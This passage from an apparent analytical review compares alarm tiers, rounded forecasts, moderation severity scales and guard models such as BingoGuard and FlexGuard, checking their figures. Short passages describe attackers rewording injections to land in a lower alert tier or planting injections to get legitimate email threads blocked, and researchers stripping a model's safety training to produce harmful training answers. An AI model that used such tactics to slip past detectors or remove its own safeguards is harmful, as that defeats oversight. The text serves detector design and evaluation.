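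The laboratory later tested such an alarm, which went off only when the four-level system would have shown amber or red. About 69% of its alarms were correct, and participants responded to nearly all of them. These participants missed fewer faulty containers than those using any of the other systems, even though their alarm failed to go off for more of the faulty containers. They were also the best at telling faulty containers from good ones.

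Blackwell's theorem implies that an ideal decision maker would do at least as well with the four colours as with this blurred copy of them, but these participants did worse with the four colours. The experiment is direct evidence that people can make better decisions with a coarser signal. It had only about 15 people per system, and the researchers had told participants how often each type of alert was correct.

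The gain also depended on where the threshold was set. The ordinary two-level alarm, which had a low threshold, gave the worst results, so a designer who merges tiers at the wrong point could make decisions worse.

In all these experiments, 30% of the containers were faulty. The alarm system gave a red alarm for 14 of 30 faulty containers and 2 of 70 good ones, so a red alarm multiplied the odds of a fault by about 16, and 88% of red alarms were correct. If one in 10,000 containers had been faulty and the system had been equally good at recognising them, only about 0.16% of red alarms would have been correct, and people would probably soon have stopped responding to red alarms as well.

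### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the plan's probability of success at about 30%. Their report to President Kennedy said it had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) uses this episode to introduce the testable question of whether forecasters' exact percentages contain information that such phrases lose.

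The researchers used 888,328 forecasts made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,832 volunteers gave probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above two-thirds became 83.3%.

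They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). A lower score is better. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score after rounding, with the median across questions in brackets. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

| Forecasters | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven unequal bins |
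|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Rounding forecasts to three bins, the equivalent of low, medium and high, reduced accuracy relatively little for ordinary forecasters and a great deal for superforecasters. The largest percentage increases in error arose partly because the superforecasters' errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives a probability of 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the squared error is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest of three bins, raises the squared error to 0.028, about 70 times as much.

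The two sets of seven bins show that the position of the boundaries can matter as much as the number of bins. The unequal bins follow the official scale for US intelligence analysts, on which the lowest term, "remote", covers only 1% to 5%. The 2% forecast becomes about 3% on this scale but 7.1% with seven equal bins. Attack detectors need narrow tiers near zero even more, since nearly all the messages they examine are harmless.

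Rounding sometimes helped. When Friedman and colleagues rounded the most extreme forecasts of people who weren't superforecasters into seven equal bins, the average Brier score got worse but the median improved slightly. Under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, both the average and the median improved. A detector that gives many attacks a score near zero is also making confident mistakes, so it might benefit from coarser output too, although recalibrating it would keep more of the information.

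The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 bins. Practice, an hour of training in probability and working in a team were all associated with being able to use a finer scale. Education and mathematical ability made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for forecasting skill. The number of levels worth reporting therefore depends on how good the source is, and reporting a weak detector's scores in seven tiers may lose almost nothing.

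These figures measure lost accuracy, not worse decisions. Nobody in the study read or acted on the rounded forecasts. With three tiers cut at 0.02 and 0.9, the email assistant took exactly the right actions at its original costs, even though rounding its scores to the tiers' midpoints would probably have worsened their Brier score.

### From faulty containers to attackers

The alarm results don't contradict the forecasting results, because the alarm experiments never compared tiers with a number. They mostly compared two levels with three or four, and the extra levels added information, just as finer bins do. People used this information to decide which alerts to spend time on. But many participants with four levels treated them roughly as two, and others did better with a two-level alarm that had a higher threshold. A program that calculates expected losses doesn't have this difficulty and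 can use every reliable digit.

None of these results covers a source of danger that reacts to the alert. A faulty container's molecular weight doesn't change in response to the alerts, but an attacker who learns that analysts skip yellow alerts can try to write messages that receive a yellow alert instead of a red one.

The three-level experiment can illustrate the possible damage. The system gave 16 red alarms, 14 of them correct, and 52 yellow warnings, 15 of them correct. Participants responded to all the red alarms and 12 of the yellow warnings, so on average they would have caught about 17 of the 29 faults. Suppose the 14 faults behind the red alarms were attacks, and the attackers reworded them just enough to trigger yellow warnings instead. There would then be 66 yellow warnings, 29 of them for real attacks, and analysts who responded to yellow warnings at the same rate as before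 would catch about seven.

A continuous score doesn't prevent this, because attackers can also aim for a number just below the threshold. But a team that kept the scores might notice an unusual cluster there, which a single yellow tier would hide.

Attackers can also use hard stops to block legitimate work. At the tiered hospital, hard stops guaranteed compliance with the most severe alerts, and patients had no reason to trigger them on purpose. But someone who wanted to disrupt a company could add an obvious injection to a thread of genuine supplier emails so that the detector would block the whole conversation.

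## Severity tiers in content moderation

Content moderation software looks for hate, threats and other harmful material in posts, images and chatbots' answers. It overlaps with attack detection because a successful jailbreak often produces a harmful answer. Among the large services, Microsoft's reports severity, OpenAI's and Google's report something closer to a probability, and Meta uses both for separate purposes.

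### Microsoft's eight levels

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety checks text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It gives each text a whole number from 0 to 7 in each category. Microsoft defines this number as the severity of the consequences of showing the content, and gives a description and an example for every level. Azure has a separate tool for prompt injections, Prompt Shields.

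Users can also ask for a trimmed scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6, which merges each odd level with the even level below it. Images on their own only ever get these four values. The middle of the violence scale shows what the merging does:

| Full scale | Microsoft's example | Trimmed scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A claim that physical punishment corrects bad behaviour and doesn't harm children | 2 |
| 3 | "Some people just need to be slapped" | 2 |
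| 4 | A claim that victims of abuse deserve to be hit | 4 |
| 5 | Advice on how to kill a stranger and not get caught | 4 |

Suppose a parenting forum wants to allow debate about smacking but not posts that call for hitting people. On the full scale, it can block everything from level 3 up. On the trimmed scale, the slapping post becomes a 2, the same level as the smacking debate, so the forum has to block both or allow both. The full scale has seven places for a cut-off and the trimmed scale has three. Merging levels 4 and 5 could matter more, because a moderator who sees only a 4 can't tell whether the post is an ugly opinion or instructions for murder.

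Microsoft's filters for AI models instead use four named levels: safe, low, medium and high. An administrator picks the threshold at which content is flagged. The "low" threshold flags everything rated low or above, while "high" flags only content rated high. But Microsoft describes "low" as the least restrictive setting and "high" as the most restrictive, which looks like a mistake. Someone who followed that description and chose "high" for a children's app would let through everything rated medium, including the advice on killing a stranger.

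Azure's severity level also comes without a probability, so a 6 could be a clear case or a guess. *How do content moderation severity scores work*, from the speech-to-text company AssemblyAI, describes a format that gives each type of content detected three probabilities, for low, medium and high severity, which add up to 1. Suppose a recording gets 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the harm at each level is 1, 10 and 100. The expected harm is 0.6 + 1 + 30 = 31.6, but a single tier would show only the most likely level, "low", which has a harm of 1.

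### What a tier means at Meta

The *Hateful Conduct* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, divides prohibited attacks into two tiers of severity. Tier 1 includes slurs and comparisons of people to insects, and Tier 2 includes insults and calls for exclusion. The policy protects migrants and refugees only from Tier 1 attacks, so a call for exclusion such as "No X allowed!" breaks the policy if X is a religious group but not if X is migrants.

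Under Meta's *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, a group's tier determines how much support for it Meta removes. For Tier 1 groups, such as terrorist organisations, Meta removes every form of support. For Tier 2 groups, such as rebels who fight soldiers but don't target civilians, it removes only material support, such as fundraising. Meta would therefore leave up a post that quotes a Tier 2 group's statement without comment, but remove the same post if it quoted a Tier 1 group.

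The tiers in Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy depend on who is targeted. Tier 4 adds protections for children who aren't public figures, so it doesn't mean "least serious". A program that treated tier numbers from all three policies as one severity scale would make serious mistakes.

Meta has long preferred categories to numbers for severity. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) defined the total impact of harmful content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view. The company could count the views, but concluded that it couldn't numerically compare the impact of, say, terrorist propaganda and images of child abuse, a limit that CVSS scores share. Facebook could only sort such harms into categories and decide which to deal with first.

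Facebook assesses the probability that a post breaks the rules separately from its severity. According to *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's systems could remove a post that almost certainly broke the rules, and ranked less certain cases for human review. Meta (2024) lists three factors in that ranking: severity, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. It defines severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, which is partly a probability too. This definition makes it hard to rank a post with a small chance of causing a death against one that is certain to cause mild offence.

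### The change of January 2025

In December 2024, Meta was removing millions of items a day and estimated that 10% to 20% of these removals were mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes a new approach that the company announced in January 2025. Its systems would keep searching for illegal and high-severity violations, but Meta would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. It also raised the confidence its automated systems needed to remove anything, and in some cases required several layers of review.

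Under this policy, Meta decides whether to look for a violation largely by its severity, and whether to remove what it finds by how confident it is that the content breaks the rules. A single risk score couldn't guide both decisions, because a clear but mild insult and a doubtful death threat might get the same score.

The policy roughly fits the threshold rule for expected losses. If the loss is 20 for a mistaken removal, 100 for a missed threat, and 5 for a missed insult, the removal threshold is about 0.17 for the threat and 0.8 for the insult. Waiting for a report also adds evidence, but someone has to see the post first.

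### Fewer mistakes, and perhaps more violent content

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the US by the end of March 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. The digital rights organisation SMEX objected to the first report because a company can also make fewer mistakes by removing less. If 15% of removals are wrong, a company that removes 1,000 posts makes 150 mistakes. Removing only 500 at the same error rate cuts that to 75, even though the company's judgement hasn't improved.

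Removals did fall sharply in some areas. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Facebook acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018. Meta had also narrowed its rules on hateful conduct, so the new thresholds can't account for the whole drop.

Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure because it doesn't automatically improve when removals fall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave worldwide figures for the first time, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). If the December 2024 estimate counts the same thing, the share of removals that were mistaken fell from between 10% and 20% to about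 9%, which could be a small improvement.

Precision doesn't count the harmful posts that stay up. For those, Meta estimates prevalence, the share of all content views that are views of violating content. Most categories changed little. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
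| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributed a further rise in prevalence in the second quarter of 2025 entirely to its changes to reduce mistakes, and said it had since taken steps to counter the rise. Prevalence roughly tripled over the whole period, but the new labelling makes it impossible to tell how much of that increase came from the stricter thresholds. The 2026 figures may not be comparable either, because Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with the next report.

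Requiring more confidence before removing posts probably reduced wrongful removals, but by Meta's account it also let through more violent content. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, because the figures don't show how severe the missed posts were.

### OpenAI's scores

OpenAI's free moderation service returns a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories, plus a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. In its sample output, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The high score correctly indicates that the picture contains violence, but it doesn't measure how much harm the picture would do.

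The service instead indicates severity through its categories. "Hate" has a more serious version, "hate/threatening", and so do harassment, violence and several others. In effect, the service reports two severity tiers with a separate confidence score for each.

OpenAI's omni-moderation model is less accurate on threatening harassment and hate than on the broader harassment and hate categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect model. The model scores 0.637 for threatening harassment, compared with 0.832 for harassment, and 0.711 for threatening hate, compared with 0.790 for hate. Rare categories tend to score lower on this measure even when the detector is equally good, so the gap may partly reflect how few threats the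 test set contains.

Whether a score of 0.8 from OpenAI's moderation API means an 80% chance of a match has depended on the model version. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a forum post, quotes older documentation that said the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". When OpenAI launched the current model in 2024, it announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that it had calibrated the scores to reflect the likelihood of a match. Customers who had found a good cut-off by trial and error on the old model had no reason to expect it to work on the new one.

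OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and tells customers that rules built on the scores may need recalibration. A careful customer would keep a few thousand labelled posts, score them again after each upgrade and move the cut-off if precision had changed. Customers who use the yes-or-no flag avoid this work because OpenAI chooses the cut-off for them. According to a user in another forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, OpenAI doesn't publish these cut-offs, and they aren't 0.5. OpenAI recommends the flag for a first pass and advises against treating the scores as automatic decisions to block.

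### Perspective shuts down

Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity and similar qualities. A toxicity score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten readers would find the comment toxic, not that the comment has an 80% chance of breaking a rule. A score of 0.5 could be an accurate forecast that readers will be split. In the documentation reproduced by the moderation tool ModsysML, scores from 0.3 to 0.7 count as uncertain, and an example uses a cut-off of 0.9.

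Changes to Perspective's model have caused problems for researchers who compared new scores with old ones. HELM, a collection of tests for language models, used Perspective to measure how toxic each model's writing was. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a study that rescored the published text from 37 models with a single version of Perspective. The rankings changed although the text was the same, and one OpenAI model moved from 34th to 23rd, where a lower number means less toxic.

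Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) considers the lessons for research, much of which relied on Perspective. A website that hides comments scoring above 0.9 can't reuse that threshold with OpenAI's service, where 0.9 would be the confidence that a comment belongs to a category such as harassment.

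Tiers can also drift. If Microsoft retrained its classifier, some posts would move from level 3 to level 4, but a customer could still check the new ratings against the written definition of level 4. A score of 0.62 has no such definition, and a customer needs a large labelled sample to discover that the scoring has changed.

### Guard models learn to predict levels

Most guard models have given a verdict of safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category or a confidence score. This suits a platform only if the platform draws the line between safe and unsafe where the model's makers do. Researchers have therefore started to add severity levels. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of questions and chatbot answers from Peking University, grades harmful answers as minor, moderate or severe. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard model that gives both a verdict and a severity level from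 0 (safe) to 4.

BingoGuard has a separate rubric for each of 11 topics, such as weapons, self-harm and privacy. The researchers worked with ethics specialists to choose seven features that make an answer more or less harmful, including whether it discusses, instructs or encourages, and whether it targets one person or a whole group. For privacy, level 1 is discussing an invasion of privacy, level 2 is giving general instructions, level 3 is giving detailed instructions, and level 4 is giving instructions someone could act on at once. The harm also changes from individual at level 3 to collective at level 4.

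The training data needed harmful answers at every level, which chatbots normally refuse to write. Yin and colleagues first removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on 300 harmful answers. Other chatbots then rewrote its output to fit each of the four harmful levels, and human annotators kept the versions that fit. The researchers used part of this set to fine-tune a separate generator for each level, and labeled every answer with the level of the generator that wrote it. People inspected all 988 answers in the test set but did not check the 2,600 training labels.

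Six annotators labelled 200 of the test answers, with at least three people on each. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 for CERT/CC's analysts judging the consequences of a vulnerability. Agreement was higher, at 0.67, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, which suggests many disagreements were between neighbouring levels.

The table shows how often two guard models flagged the answers at each level, and how well BingoGuard and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, predicted the level. The F1 score, which has a maximum of 100, combines precision with the share of answers at that level that the model correctly identified.

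| Level | Flagged by LlamaGuard3 | Flagged by BingoGuard | GPT-4o's F1 with five examples | BingoGuard's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 19.3% | 60.9 | 73.0 |
| 2 | 46.4% | 75.2% | 50.4 | 78.5 |
| 3 | 77.3% | 95.2% | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 4 | 75.3% | 96.7% | 64.5 | 80.9 |
| Overall | 58.6% | 79.4% | 54.3 | 78.4 |

BingoGuard had an advantage because its training answers came from generators trained on the same pool of rewritten answers used for the test set. It might do less well on answers from ordinary chatbots. The severity levels also did little to improve its verdicts, although the abstract claims they significantly improve detection. Without them, its average was slightly higher on public benchmarks (84.5 versus 84.1) and slightly lower on its own test (78.9% versus 79.2%).

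The low detection rates at level 1 are partly deliberate. Yin and colleagues left level 1 answers out of the training data for the verdict because other organisations' policies may count them as safe. A strict platform could use the level to block answers rated 1 or higher, while a more permissive one could block only those rated 3 or higher.

Yin and colleagues also tested whether a platform could measure severity by the probability a model assigned to "unsafe" instead of by levels. They found that this probability was only weakly related to severity. In LlamaGuard3 and BingoGuard, the average probability was above 0.9 at every severity level. BingoGuard's probabilities put the answers in the wrong order of severity for 80 of 279 questions with several answers.

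These averages almost certainly exclude the answers that the models missed. LlamaGuard3 flagged only 10.2% of level 1 answers, and if the rest had probabilities below 0.5, the average for all level 1 answers couldn't have been above about 0.55. Across all answers, then, the probability must rise considerably between level 1 and level 3. But it stops indicating severity once a model has flagged an answer, which is when a moderator most needs that information.

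Yin and colleagues call the high probabilities overconfident, but a model can be right to be sure that a mild violation is a violation.

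## FlexGuard: continuous scores tested against tiers and binary labels

A platform that uses BingoGuard can block content at or above any of four severity levels, but it can't set a threshold between them. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model that rates severity from 0 to 100 and compares it with models that output severity levels or a yes-or-no verdict. It tests all the models on the same items, which makes this one of the most direct comparisons of the formats, although the models differ in much more than format.

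### One test set, three definitions of "unsafe"

The researchers, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance, first built a test set called FlexBench. It has 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses, all from public collections. Each item belongs to one of five severity tiers, which a rubric defines separately for each of seven categories of harm. The table paraphrases the rubric's examples for violence and shows what each of three policies counts as unsafe.

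| Tier | Score range | Example | Prompts / responses | Strict policy | Middle policy | Loose policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0–20 | A statement that violence is illegal | 1,000 / 1,000 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Low | 21–40 | Anger and a wish to hit someone | 250 / 250 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Moderate | 41–60 | A vague threat of revenge | 250 / 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| High | 61–80 | Directions for finding and hitting someone | 250 / 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
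| Extreme | 81–100 | A full plan with a weapon, time and place | 250 / 250 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A language model proposed a label for each item, two people checked it in turn, and a senior annotator resolved any disagreements. This raised the annotators' speed from about 25 to 90 items an hour, but they may have been inclined to accept the suggested labels.

FlexBench mostly tests the detection of ordinary harmful content, since only 130 of the prompts and 5 of the responses are in the jailbreak category. The rubric also grades jailbreak attempts mainly by technique. Simple role-play is moderate and a multi-turn attack is high, whether the target assistant can send files or only summarise newsletters.

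### How FlexGuard learns a score

FlexGuard starts from Qwen3-8B, a general language model. Its training data came from two public collections labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", so the researchers had a stronger model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6-Pro, assign severity scores using the rubric.

The judge chooses a tier, starts from that tier's base score (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and adds or subtracts a few points. The result is essentially a tier with small adjustments, though these can push an item into the next tier. For example, a response in the high tier starts at 70. If it gains 8 points for intensity, 3 for a major risk factor and 3 because most of the text is harmful, it ends up at 84, in the extreme range.

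The researchers then rescaled the scores to agree with the original labels. A raw score s becomes 0.4s if the item was labelled safe, and 40 + 0.6s if it was labelled unsafe, so a raw score of 70 becomes 28 or 82. On 1,000 items that people labelled from scratch, rescaling raised the judge's agreement with the human labels from 69.9% to 72.1% for prompts and from 63.2% to 65.1% for responses. Ding and colleagues call this step "calibration", but the score is still a severity rating, not a probability.

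Training has two stages. The first fine-tunes the model on the judge's written reasoning, categories and scores. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight answers for each item and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. An answer earns 1 point for the right category and loses 1 for the wrong one. It also receives a reward for its score:

score reward = 2 − 4 × |predicted score − target score| / largest possible error

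The model gets partial credit for a prediction close to the target. If the target is 82, a prediction of 0 has the largest possible error, 82, and earns −2. A prediction of 60 is off by 22 and earns 2 − 4 × 22/82 = 0.93.

### Results on FlexBench

A FlexGuard user can set the cut-offs at the rubric's tier edges (20 for the strict policy, 40 for the middle one and 60 for the loose one) or tune them on labelled examples. Ding and colleagues tuned them by choosing the cut-off with the highest F1 on a separate set of 400 items.

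They adapted the other guard models in the same way. For BingoGuard and a model they trained on the PKU-SafeRLHF data, both of which output severity levels, they chose the best level for each policy. For models that answer "safe" or "unsafe", such as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, they set a cut-off on the probability of "unsafe". They gave general models such as GPT-5 written instructions for each policy. The table gives each model's average and lowest F1 across the three policies.

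| Model | Prompts: average | Prompts: worst | Responses: average | Responses: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned cut-offs | 81.78 | 78.26 | 80.29 | 75.81 |
| FlexGuard, tier edges | 80.29 | 76.63 | 78.69 | 75.81 |
| BingoGuard (levels) | 74.22 | 68.31 | 76.59 | 74.80 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (levels) | – | – | 76.88 | 74.15 |
| Qwen3Guard (probability) | 75.10 | 67.06 | 76.61 | 69.16 |
| WildGuard (probability) | 70.79 | 59.20 | 65.28 | 54.55 |
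| Doubao-1.8 (instructions) | 77.26 | 73.80 | 76.13 | 73.53 |
| GPT-5 (instructions) | 73.26 | 70.95 | 77.43 | 74.07 |

FlexGuard has the best average and the best worst-case result on both halves of the test. The researchers emphasise how much the other models' results fall when the policy changes. For example, Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts drops by a relative "19.2%" between the strict and loose policies, or 16 points, from 83.01 to 67.06.

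Some of that fall comes from the share of unsafe items in the test. Half the items are unsafe under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one, and F1 tends to be lower when unsafe items are rarer. If a detector caught 80% of unsafe items and flagged 15% of safe ones under both policies, its F1 would still fall from 82.1 to 71.1. FlexGuard also isn't always the steadiest model. On responses, its best and worst results are 6.9 points apart, compared with 3.6 for BingoGuard, although FlexGuard scores higher under every policy.

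### Weak baselines and arithmetic errors

The tuning seems to have failed for some of the competing models. A detector that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the middle one, and these are exactly WildGuard's tuned scores on responses. Under the middle policy, WildGuard's ordinary yes-or-no verdict scored 77.54, 23 points higher than with the tuned cut-off. Tuning also lowered BingoGuard's average on prompts, from 75.73 to 74.22.

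The general models had a different disadvantage. The instructions printed in the paper don't describe the five tiers. They also give the same standard for the strict and middle policies on prompts, and for the middle and loose policies on responses. If the researchers used these instructions, GPT-5 received no indication that the line between safe and unsafe differed within each pair.

The February 2026 preprint of the paper, which Ding and colleagues published at a conference in July, also contains numerical errors. It gives FlexGuard's advantage over GPT-5 on responses as 9.64%, but FlexGuard's average of 80.29 is only 3.7% higher than GPT-5's 77.43. Comparing FlexGuard's average on responses with GPT-5's average on prompts would give about 9.6%, so the researchers may have used the wrong column. The preprint also gives BingoGuard's largest drop on prompts as 15.7%, but the drop calculated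 from its results table is 16.5%.

### The same model with five tiers

If software replaced each FlexGuard score with the name of its tier, decisions under all three policies would be the same as with cut-offs at the tier edges, except for scores exactly on an edge. The results with those cut-offs therefore show roughly how well the same model would do if it reported tiers.

| Policy | Prompts: tier edges | Prompts: tuned | Responses: tier edges | Responses: tuned |
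|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80.63 | 83.99 | 75.81 | 75.81 |
| Middle | 83.60 | 83.08 | 83.22 | 82.68 |
| Loose | 76.63 | 78.26 | 77.03 | 82.38 |
| Average | 80.29 | 81.78 | 78.69 | 80.29 |

Tuning FlexGuard's cut-offs instead of using tier edges adds only 1.5 points on prompts and 1.6 on responses. On prompts, FlexGuard beats BingoGuard's untuned average by 6.1 points with tuned cut-offs and by 4.6 with tier edges. On responses, it beats BingoGuard's tuned average by 3.7 and 2.1 points, respectively. FlexGuard therefore keeps about three-quarters of its advantage on prompts, and a little over half on responses, without the finer scale.

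All of the gain on responses comes from the loose policy, and the rescaling may explain it. An item with a raw score of 35 is in the low tier, which the loose policy allows. But if the item was labelled unsafe in the original collection, its training target becomes 61, just above the loose cut-off of 60. FlexGuard's developers could correct for this by moving a tier boundary, without showing users a score.

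Gains of this size are also hard to tell from chance. Under the loose policy, each half of the test has 500 unsafe items, so a measured detection rate of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The comparison between cut-offs is somewhat more precise because both are tested on the same items, but the paper gives no margin of error for it.

Qwen3Guard allows a similar comparison because it normally gives one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. A user can count "controversial" as either safe or unsafe. With the better choice for each policy, the labels average 73.55 on prompts and 77.83 on responses, compared with 75.10 and 76.61 for the tuned probability. Making that choice after seeing the test results slightly favours the labels, but the probability shows no consistent advantage here either.

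Ding and colleagues did not run the cleanest test, which would be to train one copy of the model to output tiers and another to output scores, using the same data.

### Severity information or a numerical format?

They did train several versions of the model to find out which parts of their method matter:

| Training | Prompts: average | Prompts: worst | Responses: average | Responses: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
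| Safe/unsafe labels | 64.31 | 59.49 | 64.60 | 56.17 |
| Random scores that fit those labels | 64.55 | 51.87 | 58.52 | 46.74 |
| The judge's severity scores | 66.96 | 73.14 | 75.28 | 72.75 |
| The judge's scores, rescaled | 77.85 | 72.33 | 77.67 | 74.09 |
| Full method, with reinforcement learning | 81.78 | 78.26 | 80.29 | 75.81 |

The second version tests the effect of the numerical format alone. It gave safe items random target scores averaging 20 and unsafe items random target scores averaging 80, so the model learned to output numbers but got no information about severity. Its average rose by 0.24 points on prompts and fell by 6 on responses. With the judge's rescaled severity scores, the averages were more than 13 points higher than with safe/unsafe labels. Reinforcement learning helped only when it rewarded accurate scores. When the researchers rewarded only the category, the averages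 fell to 69.69 on prompts and 65.75 on responses.

The third version's average on prompts, 66.96, is lower than its worst result, 73.14, which is impossible. The two numbers may have been swapped. The other rows, and the same version's results on responses, still support the conclusion that severity information matters more than the numerical format.

The size of the gain is less certain, because the version with safe/unsafe labels is surprisingly weak. WildGuard, trained on one of the same two collections, averaged 71.26 on prompts and 73.04 on responses with its ordinary verdicts. A better-trained safe/unsafe model would have left less room for improvement.

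Training on the judge's output also taught the model to write out its reasoning, which could have helped by itself. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guard models on the same data with and without reasoning and found that reasoning did not improve their accuracy. This makes it more likely that the severity scores produced FlexGuard's gain. But Na suggests that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help, and placing an item in one of five tiers could require more reasoning than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

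### One rubric for training and testing

FlexGuard was trained on the same rubric that defines FlexBench's tiers, and the same judge may have helped label both datasets. The paper reports that people agreed with the model that proposed FlexBench's labels 69.9% of the time on prompts and 63.2% on responses, and it gives the same figures for Doubao-1.6-Pro on the training data. BingoGuard was trained on a different severity rubric, so some of its apparent errors on FlexBench may reflect a difference between the rubrics in where moderate harm begins.

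On public benchmarks, which label content as safe or unsafe using one fixed line, FlexGuard's advantage almost disappears. Its F1 averages 84.16 on five sets of prompts, compared with 84.36 for BingoGuard, and 87.62 on six sets of responses, compared with 87.59 for Qwen3Guard. (The paper lists FlexGuard's averages as 84.02 and 88.32, but these don't match its results for the individual benchmarks.) These benchmarks don't test how well a model adapts to a new policy, but the results suggest that FlexGuard is not a much better detector in general.

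A company with its own written policy could have a strong model label examples according to that policy and then train a guard model on them, as the researchers did with their rubric. The results on FlexBench suggest that this would help more than switching from tiers to scores.

### Later studies

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested several guard models, though not FlexGuard, on what appears to be the same FlexBench benchmark. They also tested a simple model that counts words. It ranked a random unsafe item above a random safe one 68% to 80% of the time, depending on the policy and the half of the test, compared with 74% to 85% for four existing guard models.

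The word-counting model had an advantage because it was trained on FlexBench items. Its results still show that vocabulary alone predicts the labels fairly well, so a high FlexBench score is weak evidence that a model can distinguish fine differences in severity. Even so, the researchers considered only two of the seven rule-compliance benchmarks a fair test, and FlexBench was one of them.

A closer check on the value of scores comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, who trained guard models of three sizes to judge images, requests and responses. They averaged F1 over 11 tests with safe/unsafe labels:

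| Training and output | Average F1 across the three sizes |
|---|---|
| Two labels | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five levels | 77.9–78.7 |
| Score calculated from the five-level model's probabilities | 79.6–80.9 |
| Score from a component trained on the order of the levels | 80.4–81.2 |

The third row uses the same trained model as the second. If that model gives a 60% probability to the middle level (worth 50 points) and 40% to the next one up (worth 75), the score is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 75 = 60. Switching from levels to this score added about two points, close to the gain from tuning FlexGuard's cut-offs. Wang and colleagues chose score cut-offs ranging from 20 to 65 across the tests, which five levels could only approximate.

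The ten-point gain from two labels to five levels is harder to interpret. The five levels reflect how far three existing guard models agreed that an item was unsafe, so they are closer to a probability than to a severity rating. The two-label version also trained only on items where the three models were unanimous, which excluded borderline cases.

Wang and colleagues also asked people which of two items was riskier, with "equal" as a third option. When the scores differed by less than 5 points, people chose the higher-scoring item 34.4% of the time. This rose to 52.5% for gaps of 5 to 15 points and 86.8% for gaps of 15 to 30. If a gap must be at least about 15 points to be reliable, a scale of 0 to 100 has about seven useful levels.

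FlexGuard has not had the same test. Ding and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.82 between the judge's scores and the tiers people chose. The judge's scores therefore generally rise with severity, but the correlation doesn't show how large a difference between two scores must be to be meaningful. FlexGuard's output is also partly random, so the same message can get a different score on a second run. The researchers averaged their results over three runs but did not report how much individual scores varied.

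## Prompt-injection detectors: what they report and how far the numbers can be trusted

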